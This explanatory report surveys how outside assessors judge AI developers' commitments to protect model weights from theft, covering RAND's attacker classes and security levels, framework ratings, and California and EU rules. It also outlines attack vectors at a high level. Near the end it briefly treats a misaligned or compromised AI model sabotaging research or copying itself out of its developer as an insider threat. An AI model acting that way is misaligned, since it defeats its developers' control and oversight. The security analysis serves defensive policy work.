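# Outside assessments of whether AI developers' security commitments match the real threat

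## What a security commitment is and who assesses it

The companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on how they will manage the models' most serious dangers. Most of these policies include a security commitment, which is a promise about how well the company will protect a model from theft, against which attackers, and from what point on. Since about 2024, a small group of outside think tanks, nonprofits and individual researchers has examined these commitments. They mainly ask whether companies plan for the attackers with the most reason and ability to steal a model, above all the intelligence services of large states.

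### Model weights and what theft changes

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good, so the file contains what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, compares what it takes to make such a file with what it takes to use a stolen one. Making it takes data, expertise and an enormous amount of computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief needs far less. They need computing power to run the model, which the report estimates costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). They also need the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together,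 which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be possible to work out from the file itself.

Ordinary users type into an app, or connect their own software to the company's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the company runs the model for them without giving them the file. Because every exchange passes through the company, it can block a request for help with a nerve agent, screen the answer, keep a log, close the account, and repair a weakness once somebody finds it. Even if a user gets past the safeguards and obtains a forbidden answer, the company still holds the model and can respond.

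Someone who copies a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the company can't filter or log its use or close an account. The copied model will still tend to refuse certain requests, as it was trained to, but a determined person can soon overcome this by training it further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists such "fine-tuning attacks" among the pressures that safeguards should withstand. The company also can't recall a copy. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

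*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, distinguishes "containment measures" from "deployment measures". Containment measures are the information security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from escaping by copying itself out. Deployment measures include filters and usage monitoring. A company can be excellent at one and poor at the other, and a security commitment concerns containment. Nevo and colleagues likewise exclude misuse through a legitimate API from their scope.

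Customers expect the model to answer over the internet at any hour, so a company can't just lock the file away. The weights have to sit on machines that the outside world can reach in some way. The file's size helps the defender a little, because a leading model's weights run to terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. Most uses of the model also don't require anyone to read the full weights, so a company can put a copy-resistant interface in front of them.

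Besides a model's weights, the techniques and know-how that make models better are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, deals with these insights, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. But the published commitments, and the assessments of them, focus on the weights. Securing weights is relevant only when the developer keeps them private, because guarding its own copy serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

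### Safety frameworks

A security commitment is usually part of a developer's safety framework, a longer document that sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since. By December 2025 twelve had done so, and all but the Korean company Naver's covered the security of model weights.

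Most frameworks use an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that tests can detect, then the developer must apply stronger safeguards, including security measures. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

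Suppose a developer, Larkfield, publishes the following rule. If tests show that a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, Larkfield will not release it until its security can stop organized criminals and any single employee acting alone. Larkfield's staff run the tests when a new model nears completion. If the model fails to guide the graduate, the existing security is enough under the rule. If it succeeds, Larkfield has to raise its security to the promised level or hold the model back.

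Larkfield's rule covers criminals and lone employees but doesn't mention foreign intelligence services, which leaves them out. It also applies only from release, although the weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them. OpenAI's framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, accounts for this earlier risk. A model that reaches the company's "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, but it needs security controls while OpenAI is still developing it.

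Security costs money and slows research, so the if-then form ties how much security a company should have to how dangerous its model would be in the wrong hands. Nevo and colleagues add that the right level also depends on whether comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. The promised security has to be strong enough for the capability that triggers it. Stelling and colleagues hold that a developer should back each pairing with an analysis showing that the remaining risk stays below a stated limit, leave a margin because capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, and commit to pausing if it can't reach the required level of control. Larkfield has given no such analysis, so its readers have to take it on trust that a hostile state would have no interest in a model able to teach weapon-making.

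### Promise, claim and practice

An outsider assessing a developer's security could be judging what the developer has promised, what it says it has achieved, or what defenses it actually has. People easily confuse these because they might describe any of the three as "company X has good security".

Suppose Larkfield responds to criticism by rewriting its rule to include foreign intelligence services, which makes its promise very strong. A year later a model crosses the threshold, and Larkfield announces in one sentence that the required security is in place. It offers no test results or outside review, so the claim is hard to credit. Meanwhile, a contractor's account that nobody closed can still read the whole weights file. Larkfield would get high marks from a rater who grades the framework and low marks from one who grades the evidence for the announcement. A hired intruder would have the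 weights within days. Conversely, a developer with a vague, unambitious policy may run very tight security and say little about it.

Outsiders can read a developer's promise, and its claim if there is one, but they mostly cannot see its practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies, could not assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, and had to assume that official company reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that the documented commitments they studied may not reflect what a company does. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full description of the defenses would help an attacker, and Nevo and colleagues accept that developers hold information they cannot responsibly share. A high mark for a framework is therefore good evidence about its wording but rather weak evidence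 about the company's actual defenses.

### The assessors

RAND is a nonprofit research organization in California that works on public policy. Its 2024 report defines the classes of attacker and matching levels of security that most other assessors now use, but RAND leaves the rating of companies to others. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for that report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that RAND's own income and philanthropic gifts and grants funded their 2026 report on know-how, and that donors have no influence over the findings. In a related report on governing the security of advanced AI, RAND names the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy as one of its donors.

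AI Lab Watch is the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated how leading companies try to avert catastrophic risks from their models. A companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, covers the companies' claims about safety, so it comes closer than most to addressing the second of Larkfield's problems, announcements made without evidence. Stein-Perlman last updated both sites in September 2025, so they do not reflect the frameworks of 2026.

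SaferAI, a research and governance nonprofit, assesses the text of developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check it. They assess only what developers promise, and security is one part of that.

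The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. For the safety frameworks domain, FLI took its indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel did the grading. Agreement between FLI and SaferAI about a framework is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessors.

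METR quotes the frameworks side by side under common headings, including weight security, so readers can easily compare what each company wrote. It does not score them. METR is not a complete outsider, because it originally proposed this kind of document.

Other researchers have worked alone or in small groups. Stelling and colleagues list some of this work, including two sets of criteria proposed in 2024. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric of seven criteria with grades from A to F, and Titus proposed nine criteria. Neither paper graded a company. Others have critiqued particular frameworks.

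### The legal weight of the wording

The wording of developers' frameworks matters more now that lawmakers have begun to build on them. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties".

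The statute covers all three things an assessor might judge. It covers the promise by requiring a developer to publish its framework. It covers the developer's claims by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with that framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a suit that only the state's Attorney General can bring. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

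California's statute doesn't specify which attackers a developer must plan for, so Larkfield's first rule, which doesn't mention foreign states, would be as lawful as the second and safer to sign. A developer may also change its framework, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days, and it may make redactions needed for cybersecurity. The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, and a competent spy would avoid causing either for a long time.

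The European Union's rules come closer to addressing who the attackers are. Its AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply, though adherence is not conclusive proof. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text from the Future of Life Institute. Signatories commit to adopting a framework that describes, among other things, the security they would need at each level of risk.

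Measure 6.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security should protect against. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. The measure does not name states, so they are covered only if the signatory expects them to be a threat. The security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

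Even so, Measure 6.1 requires signatories to answer the assessors' question themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2025) set the measure beside the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in a sheet of evidence on how companies treat risk. In a report on each model, signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office how their defenses meet the goal they chose and how far those defenses align with international standards or other guidance. The European Commission's text gives only one example of such guidance there, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

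## RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

A promise to keep out "state actors" is ambiguous, because the same intelligence service might assign a hundred people to one target for a year and a thousand people to another for several years. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, sorts attack operations into five classes by their resources, then defines five levels of security by the class that each would probably stop. Developers and their critics can use these classes and levels to specify which attacks they mean.

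General cybersecurity guidance had been moving away from fixed levels and toward letting each organization define its own needs. RAND (2024) accepts that this is reasonable when a company that misjudges its attackers mainly hurts itself. But a stolen model could hurt people who have no dealings with the company, so they have a stake in what its security team considers good enough. Without a common scale, two competent teams can reach very different conclusions.

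### Five classes of attack operation

Nevo and colleagues call the classes of attacker operational capacities and number them OC1 to OC5. The figures are rough upper limits on the resources a single operation can use.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the operation starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
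| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
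| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These are classes of operation, so one attacker can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group that tries the same attack on many companies at once is running an OC2 operation, even if it could run a more advanced one. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and they keep OC5 for a handful of targets. In a podcast interview soon after the report came out, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo compared OC4 to a country's army and OC5 to its special operations units. He added that most countries can manage OC4 at most. A developer that could stop OC4 operations would therefore be well protected against most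 states, but it might still lose its weights to one of the few states capable of OC5, if that state wanted them badly enough.

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and senior researchers who decide to steal a model. Such a researcher has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to gain. Nevo and colleagues group the two because defending against either costs roughly the same and many of the defenses overlap. They also warn that the class names are only illustrative, and that the definition takes precedence where it conflicts with the name.

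### How RAND estimated what each class can do

The scale rests mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six were government national security staff, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND also drew on several hundred written sources.

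RAND's researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing staff, compromising a supplier or breaking in with weapons. The researchers included a vector if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Readers can't check the secret cases, but the researchers relied on them for only a few advanced techniques.

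They then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The assumed target is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. If a vector consists of defeating a particular defense, the company has that defense too. Success means getting meaningfully closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away.

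In candidate placement, the attacker gets the developer to hire someone who is loyal to the attacker from the first day. An amateur with a few days and $1,000 scores 1, as do a professional hacker working alone for several weeks and ten experienced criminals with several months and $1 million. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that few organizations would try this, because training exceptionally good candidates takes a lot of resources. A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency scores 3, roughly an even chance, and a top-priority one scores 5. The public evidence behind these scores is thin. Nevo cited Kim Philby, whom the Soviets recruited as a Cambridge student and steered into the British government, but said it would be really hard to tell how common such cases are.

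Other vectors are feasible for much less capable attackers. Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about, scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for OC1 through OC5. Of the 38 vectors, amateurs score 1 on 28, OC4 operations score 5 on 9, and OC5 operations score 5 on 20.

Nine attack vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though RAND's report gives the number as eight in its main text and about a dozen in its summary. The nine include candidate placement and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electricity use. A developer that plans only for criminals can leave out defenses against all nine.

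The scores also describe a single attempt, and a defender's risk grows with repeated attempts. If ten independent operations each had a 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### The five security levels

Each security level matches the class of attacker with the same number. The right-hand column gives a few of the measures RAND suggests for each level.

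| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; basic security training |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers; compulsory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
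| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most of the operations it is meant to stop. For SL5, the top level, RAND requires only a plausible claim that the system can thwart most of the operations SL5 is meant to stop. Even a company that reached SL5 should expect some top-priority operations to succeed.

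RAND placed each measure by finding the weakest class of attacker that scored above 1 on the vector the measure guards against. For example, candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so measures aimed specifically at it belong in SL4, which includes an advanced insider threat program and occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, because some measures depend on others and a good system needs extra layers in case one fails.

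The lists are cumulative and contain 167 measures, by Nevo's count. A company can't substitute one kind of protection for another, because even with excellent network security it could lose its model through a forgotten copy of the weights. SL2 leaves a particularly large gap, since it isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

### Goals and benchmarks

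Each level has a goal, the class of attacker it should stop, and a benchmark, the measures RAND estimates are the minimum for meeting that goal. A developer can adopt the goal or the benchmark without the other. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, announces that it will bring its security to SL4. If it means the goal, it is promising that most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies will probably fail, and it can choose how to achieve that. If it means the benchmark, it is promising to put certain controls in place. It could keep that promise and still lose its weights to a routine state operation because those controls turned out to be inadequate. Looser wording makes it harder to tell what a developer has promised. Google DeepMind, for example, has described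 its recommended controls as "generally aligned" with RAND's levels.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the authors don't expect everyone to implement exactly these measures, but that a company needs something comparable if it hopes to be secure against the attackers in question. On this reading, a missing measure is a reason to ask what the company does instead.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that involves security staff from AI companies, keeps RAND's goal for SL5 but replaces its list of security measures. The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), starts from an existing US government catalog of security controls and specifies what SL5 would add. Machines that handle weights would sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth would keep the weights in even if other defenses failed.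 Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted media, which the authors concede might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

The draft also covers more than RAND's report did, including research software and protection against tampering. It leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. The draft therefore does not yet establish that a company following its list would achieve the goal.

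### Developers' security in 2024

Nevo and colleagues named eight urgent priorities that frontier companies had not yet fully put in place, although most were feasible within about a year. Several were fairly basic, including gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, and hiring outside experts to attempt realistic break-ins. Many interviewees believed that companies had already adopted a good number of the measures, especially at the lower levels. The report did not rate individual companies.

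In the interview, Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. He explained his worry with a calculation. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights and that each has a 2 percent chance of leaking them. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

Nevo assumes the 98 percent figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 percent per person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 percent. Most staff could instead work through copy-resistant interfaces that run only approved operations, a remedy that doesn't require a precise figure.

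RAND's authors judged SL5, the top level, "currently not possible", mainly because a model that serves customers can't sit on an isolated network. They did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. They estimated that the missing technology might take around five years to develop and deploy, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Nevo later proposed a national program to develop the technology in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

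A company couldn't reach SL4 with off-the-shelf products either. The SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. The experts agreed to a surprising degree that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

The scale originally covered only one asset, but in 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind the models. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance.

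The paper draws on consultations with 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and half remotely. It starts with the 38 attack vectors for weights and adds six that matter for ideas, such as drawing an insight out of someone in conversation, reading it over a person's shoulder, or getting it from a former employee.

Unlike a large weights file, a valuable technique may fit into a few sentences, and a company can't confine it to a few servers because copies exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. One example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Workshop participants thought that an insight like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The experts considered several ways to obtain such ideas feasible even for amateurs, because they depend more on the defender's carelessness than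 on the attacker's skill.

Guarding ideas therefore means restricting people, mainly by dividing up knowledge so that no single person holds all of it. The paper's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) do this more strictly at each level. Under ISL2, teams should share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL4 adds strict rules on international travel and a duty to report relationships. At ISL5, the company bans remote work on the protected insights and may house researchers on site. Participants disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Most of those from the intelligence community thought the physical protections were essential against states, but some from conventional cybersecurity doubted it.

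How much this matters for a commitment that covers only weights depends on the thief. Stolen weights give anyone with modest computing power a working model. A stolen technique is of little use without computing power, data and skilled engineers, but a state that has all of these can apply it to every model it later trains. A weights-only commitment therefore protects more against someone who wants to misuse one dangerous model than against a rival state that wants to build its own.

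Larkfield might bring its weights to SL4 and leave its ideas at ISL2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this reasonable for a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target. A foreign agency could then learn Larkfield's best training method from a researcher who talks too freely, without Larkfield having broken any promise. Protecting ideas more strongly than weights makes little sense, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them.

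### How far the scale can be trusted

The scores in the 2024 table are based on expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND couldn't compute true averages. It used its own judgment of the center of opinion instead, setting aside claims that documented cases contradicted.

The experts largely agreed on what it takes to stop weak attackers (SL1 and SL2), but disagreed fundamentally about strong ones (SL4 and SL5). Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is therefore least certain for judging protection against states.

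When Rodriguez and Harris asked Nevo how confident anyone could be, he argued that past breaches have already shown that standard industry practice isn't enough. He also argued that defense can't be hopeless, because states have sometimes failed to get secrets they wanted. The second argument seems weaker. A government may have kept its secret by means that no company with customers and a research program could accept, and Nevo himself acknowledged "huge uncertainty" about what such a company would need.

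If the scores are wrong, they may well be too low. Many national security experts told the authors that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo gave the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes that researchers publicly discovered in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the method since the mid-1970s, and that the US National Security Agency had known before that. Estimates based on publicly known attacks would miss any present-day equivalent.

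A second limitation is that the levels are not certifications. The report sets no pass mark, and RAND says that judging which real systems meet the requirements is difficult and even controversial. A company that announces it has reached SL3 is giving its own opinion unless someone independent has checked. Nevo recommends a red team, a group of experts who try to steal the weights, and says it must come from outside the company if the public is to rely on the result. No red team can fully imitate a thousand-person state operation, so he suggests giving the team advantages, such as inside information or a few free passes through defenses to stand in for zero-days. If the team then succeeds, the company can't dismiss the result by saying that a real attacker wouldn't have had those advantages.

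AI may be changing which attackers belong in which class. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can solve a set of practice hacking challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The paper calls it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already. Solving practice challenges doesn't show that novices could breach a well-defended company. But amateurs used to depend on tools written by more skilled people, and that dependence was much of the difference between OC1 and OC2.

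Stronger attackers have been short of experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives the difficulty of assembling enough of them as one reason cyber operations have rarely had broad strategic effects. RAND defines OC4 and OC5 largely by how many experts they employ, so AI agents that do part of an expert's work would give smaller groups access to some of that capacity. *Offense at Scale*, from Irregular, the security company headed by Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, similarly warns that AI lets attackers cover more of a large organization's exposed systems and succeed more often at complex attacks.

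There is also evidence that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do more of what they already did. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes operatives who use AI to get remote jobs under false identities and to hold three or four of them at once. It attributes the most damaging AI-enabled operations to established methods used at greater scale rather than to new capabilities. That would leave the order of RAND's attacker classes unchanged, but it would still matter to defenders, because the 2024 scores assume one attempt and easier repetition raises the odds that some attempt succeeds. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends measuring the bottleneck tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

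How badly this affects a security commitment depends on whether the developer adopted the goal or the benchmark. The definitions hold up fairly well because they compare an operation with what a given number of skilled people could do. If one person with AI agents can match ten experienced professionals, that person's operation belongs in OC3. A promise to stop OC3 operations then keeps its meaning, but it covers many more potential attackers and is harder to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026.

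The scores and lists of measures go out of date faster. Nevo and colleagues marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: the five specific to AI, plus social engineering and password cracking. They did not mark the exploitation of known software flaws, where novices now seem to be gaining ability. A developer that follows the 2024 benchmark exactly could therefore keep its promise but no longer stop the attackers its defenses were chosen for.

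The five classes also assume human attackers. Thiergart and colleagues add a different kind of insider, a misaligned or compromised AI model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect many defenses against states to work against such a model too, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

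## Which attackers a developer would need to stop

Several critics who call developers' security commitments too weak say that developers need SL5, the top of RAND's scale, at which a developer could plausibly stop a leading state's top-priority operation. They argue that leading states want the weights of the best models and could steal them from a developer with weaker security. In their view, the theft would do grave harm, either because someone would misuse the model or because a careful developer would lose the time it needed to make its own AI safe. They also argue that developers can build a defense that would prevent the theft.

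Any of these steps could be wrong, and the conclusion depends on which one is. Someone who doubts that states care much about weights will be content with SL3 or SL4. SL5 will also seem pointless to someone who thinks theft would be disastrous but that no defense would prevent it, and that person may conclude that nobody should build the model.

### How much states want the weights

Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted a standard for SL5, base their case on AI that does AI research. Their main example is a company approaching full automation of that research. They argue that its model would be worth more for improving its successors and speeding up science than for answering customers, so other states would have strong reasons to acquire it or to stop a rival from having it. As evidence that this may be close, they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a remark by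 Anthropic's chief executive that AI may be one or two years from building its next generation alone. Both companies gain from such predictions, but foreign intelligence services also read them and may act on them whether or not they are right.

There is newer evidence that governments value what these models can do. Meserole (2026, *The AI Security Landscape*) testified to a US House subcommittee in June that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in their operations, from scouting networks to stealing data. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. However, the testimony is about attacks that used AI and mentions no attempt to steal a model's weights.

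A state can also want a model's weights without making them a top target, and a developer needs SL5 only if its weights are among the few targets that get a state's largest efforts. States can instead use distillation, which is cheaper than stealing the weights. They train their own model on the outputs of a better one, which they can collect through ordinary accounts. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals can use this to speed up their own AI. A state that can get much of a model's ability this way has less reason to spend years and a billion dollars on stealing the weights.

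Distillation works only if the developer lets outsiders use the model, though. If a company keeps an automated researcher for itself, theft becomes the main way left to get its capabilities. The claim that states would make stealing weights a top priority is therefore stronger for the research system that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind than for a chatbot sold to the public.

### Whether weaker security would fail

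RAND's SL4 is meant to stop only routine operations, so it is almost true by definition that a top-priority operation could beat it. But the definition doesn't settle how a real company would fare, and RAND's own experts disagreed on that question.

AI has made at least part of the attacker's work easier since RAND scored it. Meserole traces the change through software flaws that AI systems found on their own. In 2024 an agent in a US government contest found and patched one in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and a Google agent found about 20. By spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in CyBench, a standard test of hacking ability, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had broken through a complex practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Meserole argues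 that all this followed a visible trend, so a developer that set its security goals in 2024 could have expected it.

RAND gave a lone professional a low score for exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and that score now looks out of date. Less skilled criminals have become more capable too, and according to Meserole some of them sell ransomware that AI wrote for them.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers, and an AI company has better access to them than most other defenders. Meserole worries most about small operators of water systems, hospitals and local government, which have weak defenses and old software. Nevo still expects defenders to lag, because they have to evaluate and approve a new tool before deploying it across critical systems, while an attacker can just try it.

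This evidence makes SL2 and SL3 look less safe than they did in 2024. It is much less informative about the difference between SL4 and SL5, because that difference lies largely in things like planted employees or hardware altered before delivery, which AI agents don't yet provide.

### What theft would cost

One possible harm is misuse. Stein-Perlman (2025) reports in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by August 2025 four companies had said their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. He argues that theft by a state or another skilled thief matters too, because the thief might sell the weights, publish them, or store them so carelessly that someone else steals them. He writes that companies avoid discussing this possibility.

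The other harm is to the developer's lead. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has a model that can do much of its research, and its nearest rival is nine months behind. Larkfield can spend three months checking whether the model pursues goals that nobody intended, and still be ahead. If the rival copies the weights on the first day, Larkfield loses its lead, and the rival may pull ahead while Larkfield checks the model. Stein-Perlman concludes that a developer in this position can't give safety much priority without risking losing the race. He thinks that preventing such weights from spreading immediately requires SL5.

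How much of its lead Larkfield loses depends on the thief's computing power, because automated researchers need computers to run on. A rival with a tenth of Larkfield's computing power could run about a tenth as many of them, and Larkfield would begin to draw ahead again. The argument also assumes that Larkfield would use the lead its security protects for safety, rather than race anyway.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt in the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that a developer would strongly want SL5 once AI speeds up AI research tenfold. But "tenfold" could mean that software improves ten times faster, or only that ten times as much labor goes into improving it. If a shortage of something else, such as computing power, limits progress, ten times the labor might yield far less than a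 tenfold speedup. Greenblatt allowed that stopping state attackers might then not be the most important thing, though he would still want SL5.

He also pointed out that a foreign state that broke in could run its weapons research on the developer's own machines, using the developer's model, without taking the file. Limits on how fast data can leave the building would do little to stop this.

### Open-weight models and the value of theft

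Anyone can download models that are only some months behind the best private ones. A criminal who steals Larkfield's model to misuse it therefore gains only what it can do beyond the best free model, and only until the free models catch up. If Larkfield's model is slightly better than the free ones, SL5 would delay misuse of its extra capabilities by a few months, at great expense. Stein-Perlman reasons similarly about misuse through a company's own servers. He thinks a company only has to avoid adding to the help that open, poorly guarded and stolen models already give.

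A lead of a few months can still matter if the private model has crossed a dangerous threshold and the free ones haven't. It also matters more when AI is improving faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it would equal five years. If the leading company kept its best systems for internal use, the free models might also fall further behind, because their makers could no longer learn from those systems' outputs.

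Distillation may be part of the reason free models are now only slightly behind the best ones. Meserole warned that when developers openly release models distilled from better ones, malicious users get the abilities without the safeguards. The forum's members sell the models others are copying, so they have a commercial stake in this complaint. Still, if they stopped the copying, free models would probably lag further and stolen weights would be worth more.

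Open-weight models are therefore a good reason not to demand SL5 for every leading model today, but this argument is weak for a system that greatly speeds up AI research, which is the case SL5's advocates care about most.

### Raising the bar as models improve

Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for the models of August 2025, mainly because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He thought real assurance of safety already required SL5, but that even a company devoted to safety shouldn't build SL5 on its own, partly because less careful companies would rush it. He wants SL5 once AI greatly accelerates AI research.

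Christopher Painter gives another reason for drawing the line there in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. A developer can usually argue that its model lacks some dangerous ability. If the model can automate AI research, that argument fails, because the model might later acquire the ability. Painter suggests that a developer might then have to meet a "state-level" security requirement, a phrase that could mean SL4 or SL5.

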